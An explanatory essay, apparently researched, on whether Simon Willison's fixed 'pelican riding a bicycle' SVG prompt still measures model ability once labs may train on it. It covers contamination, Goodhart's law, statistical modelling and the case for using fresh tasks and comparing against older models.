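# Whether a fixed image-drawing test still measures general problem solving once models are trained on it, and how to replace it with fresh problems

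## The pelican drawing test and what it was meant to measure

The pelican test is an informal test of large language models, the text-writing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tester gives a model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and looks at the resulting picture. The programmer Simon Willison devised the test in October 2024 and has since given the same prompt to nearly every notable new model. By late November 2026 he had filed 163 blog posts under a tag for the test.

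He calls the test a joke, but AI companies now show pelicans on bicycles in their own launch material. The test was supposed to show how a model handles something new. If the people who train a model know the test in advance, a good pelican may show only that they prepared the model for it.

### Drawing in code

SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, is a text format for pictures. An SVG file lists shapes and the coordinates where they go, and a web browser turns the list into an image. Web designers use it for icons and lettering, since the shapes stay sharp at any size and anyone can edit them afterwards. A very bare bicycle takes three shapes:

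```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 120" xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg">
  <circle cx="50" cy="80" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="80" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <line x1="50" y1="80" x2="150" y2="80" stroke="black"/>
</svg>
```

The canvas is 200 units wide and 120 high, with coordinates measured from the top left corner. Each wheel is a circle with its centre at `cx`, `cy` and a radius of `r`, and the frame is a line from hub to hub. If the writer moves the second wheel 20 units to the right but forgets to extend the line, the frame stops short of the hub. The file is still valid SVG, so the browser draws the broken bicycle without an error message.

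Real answers to the pelican prompt look much the same, but are longer. Willison shared a transcript from August 2025 on the code-sharing site GitHub, where his account is simonw (2025). In it, the code from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 begins with a labelled back wheel, which is a circle of radius 35 centred on the point (120, 220).

In contrast, a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney produces the pixels of a finished picture, so nobody can select the front wheel afterwards and move it. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, considers this a serious drawback of such tools. A language model writing SVG has to know that a bicycle has a frame, pedals and handlebars and that a pelican has a pouch, and it has to choose numbers that make the parts meet. It usually does this without seeing the result, which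 Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Render-in-the-Loop*, call "blind drawing".

Overlap is particularly easy to get wrong. SVG paints shapes in the order the file lists them, with later ones on top. For a pelican astride a bicycle, the code for the far leg has to come before the frame and the code for the near leg after it. In his notes on new drawings, Willison often comments on the legs and whether they are on the correct sides of the frame.

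Liang and colleagues tested whether models draw better when they can see their work. After each step, they gave off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, an image of the half-finished canvas. The drawings barely improved, and some got worse. Feedback helped only after training. The team trained a model on about 850,000 drawings, cut into steps with the canvas shown in between, and it outperformed a rival trained on 16 million. Being unable to see the canvas is therefore only part of the difficulty, since the off-the-shelf models could see it and still could not use it to write a better next line of code.

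### A unicorn, then a pelican

Researchers used code drawing to test a model on an unfamiliar task before the pelican test existed. In early 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. He recalled on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he and his colleagues gave it mathematical puzzles and poetry to analyse, but whenever it answered well, they wondered whether the answer was already on the internet. He then asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to draw figures in their papers. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had ever put such a thing online, and his team ran further experiments to check.

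GPT-4's TikZ drawing of a unicorn became one of the better-known exhibits from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the paper Bubeck and his colleagues wrote about the model. The drawing was crude, but Bubeck counted that in its favour, telling a panel quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* that "it didn't copy it from the Internet". He concluded that the model really understood what a unicorn is. The drawing is not enough to show this. If no TikZ unicorn existed, GPT-4 cannot have copied one, but it may still have relied on TikZ drawings of other things, and one picture cannot show how much.

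Bubeck also explained why he had given up on the standard tests. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from Google, had hidden a code string in it to detect whether a model had trained on the collection, and GPT-4 could reproduce the string. Most existing tests were also too easy for GPT-4.

Willison's reasoning, a year and a half later, was close to Bubeck's, though the stakes were lower. On 25 October 2024, Willison (2024) announced in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he had decided "to roll out my own LLM benchmark" and had run the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using a script that Claude had helped him write. He chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and because he was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles were "floating around (yet)" for a model to have trained on, rightly allowing that some might appear later.

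Willison later gave more reasons for the test in a June 2025 conference talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*. He pointed out that these are text models, which "shouldn't be able to draw anything at all". Bicycles are hard to draw, and most people can't draw one from memory because they misremember how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and they are the wrong shape for a bicycle, so the model has to invent a way for one to ride.

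At least one model treated the request as a novelty. Another transcript from simonw (2025), posted that August, shows the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model called the request "oddly specific and completely unrealistic" and listed guesses about who would send it, including a child playing with words.

### What a good pelican could be evidence of

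A good drawing might show that a model can draw this picture. It might show that the model can draw in code generally, and would draw a walrus in a canoe about as well. Or it might show that the model can solve problems it has not seen before, most of which have nothing to do with drawing.

In October 2024 the prompt was new. Models had no stock of pelican cyclists to copy, so one that drew a good one had to combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, which takes some general skill at drawing in code. It was weaker evidence that a model could solve unfamiliar problems of every kind, because bicycles and SVG were already familiar. In his first post, Willison asked only how well different models could render the picture. The broader reading came later, after he noticed that for about a year the better models also tended to draw better pelicans. He has since lost most of his confidence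 in that connection.

What training does to each reading depends on the kind of training, and here some vocabulary helps.

A *fixed benchmark* is a test whose prompts are public and stay the same across model releases. The pelican test is an extreme example, with a single prompt that has been public since 2024 and has not changed.

*Contamination* is the presence of test prompts or answers in training data, whether deliberate or accidental. Labs train on text from the web, which now includes Willison's large collection of pelican drawings. Contamination does not necessarily raise the score. For example, the programmer Steve Cosman has published a set of mislabelled drawings to pollute training data, including a bear on a snowboard labelled "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1". Willison (2026) approved and added that most of the pelicans he had published would pollute it too.

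*Targeted training* is training done deliberately to raise the score on one known test. For example, a lab might pay illustrators for a thousand high-quality SVGs of pelicans on bicycles and train a model on them. The model would then draw pelicans on bicycles noticeably better than other creatures on other vehicles. Willison (2025) said in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that he would use this difference to detect targeted training.

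*Category training* means training on the whole kind of task that a test belongs to, in this case SVG drawing. Google is the clearest case. Willison describes it as the only lab whose staff he knows to have invested in SVG specifically. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) recounts that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, posted an animation that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. A lab that trains this way has not cheated in any obvious sense, because its model really can draw.

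*Transfer* is improvement on tasks other than those a model was trained on. Practice drawing pelicans might improve a model's drawings of opossums (short-range transfer) or, much less probably, its ability to find a bug in a program (long-range transfer). In April 2026, a reader who suspected that GLM-5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had been trained for the pelican test suggested asking it to draw a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. Willison was delighted with the result and found that other models did not come close. The drawing might reflect transfer from pelicans, but it might equally reflect category training or a model that is simply good at this kind of task. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

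A test is *saturated* when most strong models score near the top, so it no longer separates them. This can happen even if no model was trained on the test. "Gemini pelicans have all been great for a while now", Willison wrote in November 2026. He also asked Google's newest model for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

After targeted training, a good pelican drawing shows only that the model can draw the pelican, whereas after category training it is still evidence of skill at drawing in code. Pelican drawings cannot show whether either kind of training transfers to unfamiliar problems.

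### The drawings, 2024 to 2026

The first drawings barely resembled pelicans. Willison described one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 drawings as two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for a body and a beak like "a yellow banana smile". Two legs dangled from the bottom.

The examples in Willison's talk suggest that models improved erratically over the following months. In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 drew a bicycle and what was probably a pelican, but the pelican was not riding the bicycle. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the bird's awkward proportions by putting one bicycle on top of another. In March, OpenAI's o1-pro produced a poor drawing that cost 88 cents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a good one, with a slightly science-fiction bicycle, for about 4.5 cents.

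In November 2025, Willison still thought that even the best models drew "laughably awful" pelicans on bicycles. The exception was his favourite, from GPT-5, which had all the right pieces and a bird that was clearly pedalling. Newer models did not reliably match it. Willison (2026) recalls in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later that month and which many programmers considered the best model available, drew a strangely shaped frame and a pelican that looked like a duck.

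Then the drawings improved quickly. In February 2026 Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, rated that model's pelican as probably the best he had seen. It had a scarf blowing in the wind, a wing gripping the handlebars, a foot on the pedal and a fish in the basket. He then tried a harder prompt, asking for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage on a correctly shaped bicycle frame, and got a bird that looked partly like a frigatebird. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew much better pelicans than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, described Sol's best drawing as "a bunch of abstract shapes". Astra beat it even at Astra's lowest setting, though it did not yet reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame.

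By November 2026 the best drawings had few faults. Gemini 4 Carbon drew a pelican in a sailor hat, on what Willison called a "funky but workable" bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra drew the bicycle correctly and gave the pelican a hooked bill and a good pouch, with one wing on the handlebars and its feet on the correct sides of the frame. Other attempts still failed. Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good pelican at its second-highest setting, but at the highest it used up 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on thinking and returned no picture. GLM-5.4's bicycle did not look as if it would steer.

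This record needs some caution because it is mostly Willison's opinion of one drawing per model and setting, and a model's drawings vary from one attempt to the next. In June 2025 he tried a more systematic method. He had a cheap OpenAI model pick the better drawing in 500 pairings, at a total cost of 18 cents, and used the results to rank the entrants the way chess players are ranked.

The prompt has stayed the same, but the effort models put into answering it has changed. Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering and therefore how much the answer costs. When Willison raised Gemini 4 Hydrogen from "high" to "xhigh", the price of a pelican rose from about 4 cents to about 24, and the drawing went from plain to competitive with a more expensive model's. Some of the progress since 2024 therefore comes from models spending longer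 on the problem. It cannot all come from that, because the best GPT-6.2 Astra pelican cost just under 89 cents, almost exactly the price of o1-pro's bad one twenty months earlier.

### A joke that other people took seriously

Willison has never made large claims for the pelican test. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) writes that it began as a joke about how absurdly difficult it is to compare models, and by September 2026 Willison was calling it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark". Its silliness was also supposed to protect it from being gamed. brsolo's *Unicorn-Test*, a GitHub project that reuses the unicorn prompt on freely downloadable models, relies on the same assumption: "Nobody is gaming it deliberately, because it is too silly."

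The pelican is no longer obscure enough for that. One appeared briefly in Google's keynote in May 2025, and Willison told an audience a few weeks later that the company knew about his test. OpenAI's video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers also included one. Google promoted Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which the player explores its California campus as a pelican on a company bicycle. The founder of a software company found the prompt among requests from people abusing her free trials, and Willison presumes they were using the style of the drawing to work out which model she was running.

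Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, calls the test "one of the most famous informal benchmarks in AI" and notes that Willison's pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments about new models on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Castillo spent about 80 dollars on 1,008 drawings of various animals on various vehicles to check whether any lab had trained its models for the test.

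## The case that a fixed prompt loses its value once models train on it

When Castillo published his results in July 2026, Hacker News readers argued about whether the pelican test was still worth running. One reader's argument against it does not require proof that a lab trained on the test. As this reader understood it, the test was meant to show how well new models solve novel problems, ones they haven't been trained on. The reader was glad that models had clearly become better at SVG, but thought this left the test "largely worthless now" for anyone without a particular interest in SVG. The reader wanted testers to think up new problems each time and give them to all the models, including previous ones. One suggestion in the same exchange was a crossword in the shape of a pelican, with clues about bicycles.

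Willison never promised as much as this reader remembered, but novelty was part of the design, and the prompt no longer has it.

In another Hacker News discussion that month, someone mocked the critics by imagining an artist denounced as a cheat for having once seen a pelican at the beach. A reader replied that the pelican is a sight-reading test. In sight-reading, a musician plays a piece from the page without having seen it before. If she has practised the piece for thousands of hours, she may play it beautifully, but her performance doesn't show how well she sight-reads. She may be excellent at it, and she hasn't necessarily cheated, but the examiners need a different piece to test her.

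The analogy allows for plenty of practice. Musicians prepare for sight-reading exams by reading many other pieces, and examiners don't mind, because that is how people get good at sight-reading. But if a musician has practised only waltzes and the exam piece is a waltz, the examiners learn more about how well she plays waltzes than about how well she sight-reads.

### How training gets at the test

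If a lab trains a model only on drawings of pelicans on bicycles, a good pelican is not evidence of any wider skill. A competent engineer would probably vary the animal and the vehicle. The Hacker News user OtherShrezzing suspected that a data supplier such as Scale AI sells a private collection of well-drawn SVGs of animals riding vehicles, made with Willison's test in mind. The user offered no evidence that the collection exists, and Willison answered that someone would have tipped him off by now. Willison plans to catch labs that train for his test by asking their models to draw other creatures on other vehicles. That plan would work less well if the collection existed, because a model trained on it would draw those well too. A good pelican would then show little more than that the model can draw animals on vehicles.

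Contamination can also happen without such a plan. Willison and his imitators have put hundreds of pelican drawings on the web, often with comments on which ones are good. One reader reported that the contents of his company's blog show up in models about six months after publication, although the blog gets a thousandth of Willison's traffic. Most of the published pelicans are bad, so they may not raise a model's score, but they do damage the argument from novelty, because a tester can no longer infer that the model put a good drawing together from familiar parts. This is true even if the model learned nothing from the examples, since the tester cannot know that.

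The lab itself may not know whether a higher score reflects real improvement. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI development, considers a model whose training data overlaps with its test. The training error falls and the test score rises, exactly as they would if the model were really improving, so the lab can't tell the difference from the usual measurements taken during training. It needs another check, such as holding back variants of the test, building a new test after it has finished collecting training data, or using a statistical method called membership inference to estimate whether particular texts were in the data. The argument applies best to tests with an answer key, where a leak reveals the right answer. It applies less well to the pelican test, because leaked pelican drawings are usually wrong.

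Category training is harder to object to, since the model gains a real skill. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt accept it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it still distorts comparisons. Their examples of "training on the test task" include adding question-and-answer material to a model's early training and choosing the mix of training data that gives better benchmark scores. The second practice lets a lab prepare for a test without putting anything like the test into the data.

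Researchers compared 56 freely downloadable models on two tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on each test, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

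Leaked questions could also have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues looked at two more tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model isn't shown a list of options, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in the original format as well, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple-choice questions.

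Practice can also produce more lasting gains. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied versions of a small mathematics model that various teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. By the teams' own figures, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel familiarized every model with the test by training it on one question with its answer, then on the test questions without answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for giving its own most frequent answer. After this training, the average lead almost disappeared, but one version that had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model kept a consistent lead.

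None of these experiments involved drawing, and the models were small by the standards of late 2026, but the results support the reader's complaint about SVG. If one lab has worked on SVG and another has not, the first lab's model will draw the better pelican. That matters to someone who wants icons, but it is weak evidence about which model copes better with an unfamiliar problem, because the difference may come entirely from practice with SVG.

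### Goodhart's law

Critics of the pelican test often cite Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Willison noticed that better models drew better pelicans for about a year, and this regularity held while labs had no reason to care how well their models drew pelicans.

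*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers, and not all of them require a lab to misbehave.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, picking the model that draws the best pelican partly selects for a lucky drawing, and this was true even before anyone could have trained for the test.

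In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds they were built for. Early pelican drawings differed in whether the bird was on the bicycle, while the best recent ones differ in details such as the bill and feet. General ability may have correlated with the first kind of difference but not the second.

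*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the system and changes how the measure relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two school tests whose scores usually correlate, and a teacher who trains the pupils in general test-taking. The pupils may do better on both tests and be no worse off, but the scores will probably correlate less than before because the training has changed one of the things that linked them. Category training resembles this example, while narrow targeted training is closer to another of theirs, in which the teacher alters the marks.

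The *adversarial* variant involves someone with goals of their own. The usual example is a story from colonial India, perhaps a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, this person finds a cause of the measure that was constant when the measure was chosen, and changes it. Practice at drawing pelicans fits this model well. In October 2024 every model had had almost no practice, so practice could not distort a comparison. Once a good pelican could bring publicity, labs had a reason to give their models practice.

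AI developers could also tune a model for a known prompt without considering it cheating. A Hacker News reader recalled working for a graphics chip company whose engineers ran Quake III almost constantly while trying to gain a few more frames per second, because reviewers used the game as a benchmark. They refused to make the software detect the game and switch to a special mode, because they considered that cheating, but they still made sure their chips were particularly good at running Quake.

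### How much does unequal practice matter?

Another reader objected in statistical terms that training towards a test may not improve a model's overall fitness, but it reduces the test's correlation with fitness. We can calculate the size of this reduction in a simple statistical model where each AI model's score is the sum of three parts.

```
score = general ability + task-specific training + noise
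```

General ability is what the tester wants to know. Task-specific training is the number of points a model gains from practice at this task, and noise is the luck of a particular drawing. Let ability vary between models with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 0.25, and call the variance of task-specific training V. If the three parts are independent of each other, the correlation between score and ability is

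```
r = √( 1 / (1 + V + 0.25) )
```

If no lab has trained for the task, or all have gained equally from training, V is 0 and the correlation is 0.89, so the score is a good guide to ability. The table shows what happens as the labs' gains begin to differ. Its last two columns assume that all three parts follow bell curves.

| Variance of task-specific training | Correlation of score with ability | Chance that the higher scorer of two models is the abler one | Expected ability of a model scoring 2 points above average |
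|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 85% | 1.6 above average |
| 1 | 0.67 | 73% | 0.9 above average |
| 4 | 0.44 | 64% | 0.4 above average |

When differences in training are as large as differences in ability, the test still works to some extent. When the variance in training reaches 4, so that a typical difference in training is twice as large as a typical difference in ability, the more able model draws the better pelican 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last column shows regressional Goodhart. A score 2 points above average used to indicate a very able model, but now it mostly indicates one that trained heavily on the prompt.

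These figures assume that training for the test is independent of ability. If labs with abler models also train more for the test, the score tracks ability more closely. For example, with a training variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between training and ability, the correlation between score and ability is 0.83 rather than 0.67. If labs with weaker models train more, perhaps because they have more to gain from a good score, a correlation of −0.5 between training and ability lowers the figure to 0.45. Nobody outside the labs knows which case is closer to the truth for the pelican test.

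*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who want to impress an observer and who differ in both their natural behaviour and how easily they can inflate it. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about who is good at gaming and less about natural behaviour. Showing the behaviour to additional observers can also make it less informative for the existing ones. If labs respond to publicity in this way, training differences will grow as the pelicans attract more admirers, and the pelicans will become less useful to Willison.

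Assuming bell curves is also optimistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. When the distribution of these gaps has a long tail, pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). If one lab trained heavily on pelicans while the others trained on them a little, it would create such a tail, and its model would rank first more or less regardless of its ability. The weak form seems more likely here, because practice at drawing birds on bicycles may do nothing for a model's other skills but seems unlikely to damage them much.

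Now suppose that every lab trains equally and every model gains 2 points. The variance of training is still 0, so the correlation stays at 0.89 and the ranking doesn't change, at least until the drawings are so good that the test is saturated. But the absolute scores are higher, so a model of average ability now scores what only a very able one could have scored before. A tester can still use the scores to find the best of this month's models, but not to show that models have come a long way since 2024, because the old models weren't trained on the prompt. Two models of equal ability, one from each period, would score 2 points apart.

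Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues deliberately produced this kind of false progress. They trained copies of models from before November 2023 on the kinds of tasks in the tests, then compared the copies with the originals. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the actual gap between models from before and after that date. When the researchers trained both the originals and the copies further on such tasks, the gap shrank to less than a point.

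The damage to rankings also appears in real data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on each of 24 tests and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, so two tests put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time (ignoring ties). After the researchers trained every model on practice material for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Differences in preparation therefore probably explain a good part of what had looked like differences in the models' strengths.

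### What an unseen problem restores

One solution is therefore to give all the models equal practice before the test, but that requires retraining them. This is feasible for the small, freely downloadable models in these studies, but a blogger cannot retrain GPT-6.2 Astra. The other solution is to use a problem that no model has practised, which is in effect what the Hacker News proposal suggests. A *fresh task* is a test problem that someone writes, or first reveals, after the tested models have finished training.

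A fresh task rules out narrow targeted training, because the lab doesn't know the task in advance. It also rules out contamination with the problem itself, though the training data will still include the problem's ingredients, as it included bicycles in 2024. Labs can still prepare for the kinds of task a tester might choose, but the more kinds they have to cover, the more this preparation resembles the general ability the test is meant to measure.

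A new prompt does less to counter training on a whole category of drawings. A lab that has trained on SVG drawing, or on animals riding vehicles, is well prepared for a heron on a hovercraft even if that prompt is new. One reader worried that models had learned the pattern "X doing Y" and would do badly on "X *not* doing Y" or "X and Y doing Z". If so, even small changes to the wording would be informative. But the critics' proposal requires new kinds of problem, so the crossword is a better candidate than the heron.

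Replacing the pelican with a single crossword would still favor models that happen to be better at word puzzles, which is a reason to keep changing the problem. Suppose task-specific training has a variance of 1 and the pelican's correlation with ability is 0.67. Averaging the scores of ten pelicans per model removes most of the noise but raises the correlation only to 0.70, because every drawing benefits from the same practice. Averaging scores on ten unrelated problems raises it to 0.94 if differences in preparation are equally large but independent across problems, because those differences mostly cancel out.

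The proposal's last clause, about including previous models, matters as much as the rest because nobody knows beforehand how hard a new problem is. If the latest model produces a good pelican-shaped crossword, the model may be remarkable, or such crosswords may be easy. A tester can find out by giving the same problem to last year's model. If that model also succeeds, the new model's success is not evidence of progress. Old pelican scores cannot replace this comparison, because pelican and crossword scores have no common unit, and putting different rounds of testing on one scale takes further work.

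Testers can also use old models to estimate how far a fixed prompt has drifted. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 3 points on the pelican test, but by an average of only 1 point on a varied set of fresh tasks scored on the same scale. Under the simple model above, about 2 of the 3 points come from practice at drawing and 1 from general ability. A tester who ran the fresh tasks only on the new model could not separate the two contributions.

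## The case for keeping the fixed prompt

Defenders of the pelican test argue that a lab could not cheat on it unnoticed, and that it has uses that don't depend on novelty. Few of them claim that the prompt is still new to the models. Willison himself wrote in July 2026, "So don't go using pelicans to compare models!", and then listed five things he still gets out of running the prompt.

### Would a cheating lab get caught?

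Willison's main answer to the suspicion of cheating, given in November 2025, is that labs "would get caught" as soon as he tried other creatures on other vehicles. Anyone can run this check for a few cents. Willison has told Hacker News readers that catching a lab this way is his "absolute dream situation", so a lab that trained on the one prompt would risk public ridicule to improve a single drawing.

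Willison also keeps some prompts secret so that he can check whether a model was trained on the public one. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026), he admits to "a little glint of suspicion" about the result in the title, so he asked for a flamingo on a unicycle. He preferred the Qwen model's flamingo too, and concluded that its makers weren't cheating. He can't rely on that prompt for the same check again, because later models may have trained on it.

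In 2025 Willison also argued that if labs were training on the test, it was clearly not going well, because the best models still drew terrible pelicans. He quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb is to keep making small changes that raise a score.) The argument from bad drawings has weakened as the drawings have improved, though good drawings don't prove that a lab trained for the test.

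The main objection to Willison's check is that it catches only narrow training. Google's launch animation for Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a frog on a penny-farthing, an ostrich on roller skates and a turtle doing a kickflip on a skateboard. Willison responded by quoting his own threat to test "all manner of creatures", which Google had more or less done already. In July he accepted that Google might have optimized Gemini for any animal on any vehicle. Castillo's study applied the same check much more thoroughly, with eight animals on six vehicles, but it would also miss training that broad.

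A single substitute drawing can also mislead. One Hacker News reader asked the Qwen model for a sloth on a skateboard and got something barely recognisable, while Claude Opus 4.7 drew a far better one. The sloth suggested that Qwen had been trained on the test, contrary to what its flamingo had suggested, but Qwen might simply be bad at drawing sloths. Willison's threat probably deters labs from training on the exact prompt, but a sensible lab would train on more than that prompt anyway.

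### Drawing in code is useful

Some defenders don't mind if labs train on drawing, because people need drawings. Willison jokes that he is "playing the long game" and hopes to trick several labs into devoting vast resources to cheating until one of them gives him a great pelican. A Hacker News reader said that a year earlier they couldn't get any AI to draw a simple company logo in SVG, and credited the pelicans with pressuring the labs to fix this. That may be too generous, since even Willison doesn't know whether his test influenced Google's work on SVG.

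The drawings have become useful. One reader asked Claude Fable to add a circle with a 150-mile radius to an SVG map and cut it off at certain boundaries. The model took about a minute and saved the reader five or ten minutes in Photoshop. Another used Claude to plan flower beds, with each plant drawn at its approximate mature size.

In November 2026 Willison asked Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster about the recovery of the kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. The model looked up the population figures, and he confirmed that they were correct. It couldn't see its own drawing, so he had to send it pictures of the places where the lettering didn't fit. But the result was an SVG file, so he could change any word or shape by hand. Models can use the same approach to make web pages, presentations and objects for games. Willison still thinks dedicated image models are useful for photorealistic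 pictures. He used to consider Anthropic's lack of such a model a serious gap in its products, but he changed his mind once Claude could produce good presentations and website designs by writing code.

On this view, category training is ordinary product development, and a test that encourages it does some good. But this defence gives up the test's original purpose. If a good pelican matters because drawing is useful, the pelican is a test of drawing, and someone who wants a model to find bugs has little reason to look at it. Willison thinks the test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure whether a model can operate tools reliably over a long conversation, which he thinks matters most in current models.

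The pelican prompt is also a rather limited test of drawing. For the poster, Gemini had to find facts, fit text into boxes and make corrections without spoiling the rest, none of which the pelican requires. One reader wanted a simple cartoon knife as an icon for a crime map and got bad ones from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although a knife has far fewer parts than a pelican on a bicycle. If the aim is to push labs towards useful drawing, a collection of ordinary icons, maps and diagrams would work better.

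### Comparing a model with its relatives

By September 2026 Willison had mostly stopped using the pelican to compare companies. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) writes that the most interesting insights now come from comparing models within the same family, especially across reasoning effort settings.

The fixed prompt is still useful for comparing the same model at low and high effort. Comparisons between two labs' models are distorted if one was trained more on drawing pelicans, but both effort settings of a single model have had exactly the same training. A difference between their drawings therefore comes from the extra thinking or from luck.

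Willison's best-known comparison of this kind is a grid of pelicans drawn by OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, called Luna, Terra and Sol from smallest to largest. In *GPT-5.6*, Willison (2026) published 18 pelicans, one for each size at each of six effort settings, from "none" to "max". The cheapest cost 0.71 cents and the most expensive, from Sol at max, cost 48.55 cents. On 4 September he added five from GPT-6 Astra, which has no "none" setting.

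Willison preferred Astra's low-effort pelican to every Sol pelican. It cost 9.55 cents, about a fifth of what Sol's pelican at max had cost in July. He estimated that Astra cost about twice as much per token as Sol, but it used significantly fewer tokens at each setting, so the drawings were closer in price. He also preferred Sol's drawing at "xhigh" to its drawing at max, the highest setting.

With one drawing in each cell, luck could explain a result like the last one. A Hacker News reader suggested running each model eight times, guessing that runs of the same model would differ about as much as two close models do. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Astra's lead over Sol, because Willison preferred all five Astra drawings to all six of Sol's. If the two models drew equally well and effort made no difference, every ordering of the eleven drawings would be equally likely, and Astra's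 five would take the top five places only once in 462. However, Willison knew which model had made each drawing, and that could have swayed him.

Willison also noticed in the grid that OpenAI's system counted his prompt as 16 input tokens for Astra and Luna but 26 for Sol and Terra. He wondered whether Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weak. By his own count in July, OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) turns the bare prompt into 10 tokens. The rest is presumably text that the system adds around the prompt, and two unrelated models could have added text of the same length. He had used the same method on Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, which counted 95 tokens for the pelican prompt and 86 for the word "hi". He inferred that the model might have a hidden instruction about 85 tokens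 long. These comparisons don't involve drawing, so any fixed prompt would work, including one as short as "hi".

Later that month he extended the grid to the new GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna. In *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*, Willison (2026) remarks that you can instantly see that the GPT-5.6 models used bolder, brighter colours than the GPT-6 ones. Claude Opus 5.5 at max ran out of tokens twice while still planning its pelican, and he began to suspect the setting was useless for more interesting work as well. Failure on a simple request is a good reason to be wary of the setting, but only a trial on more interesting work would confirm his suspicion.

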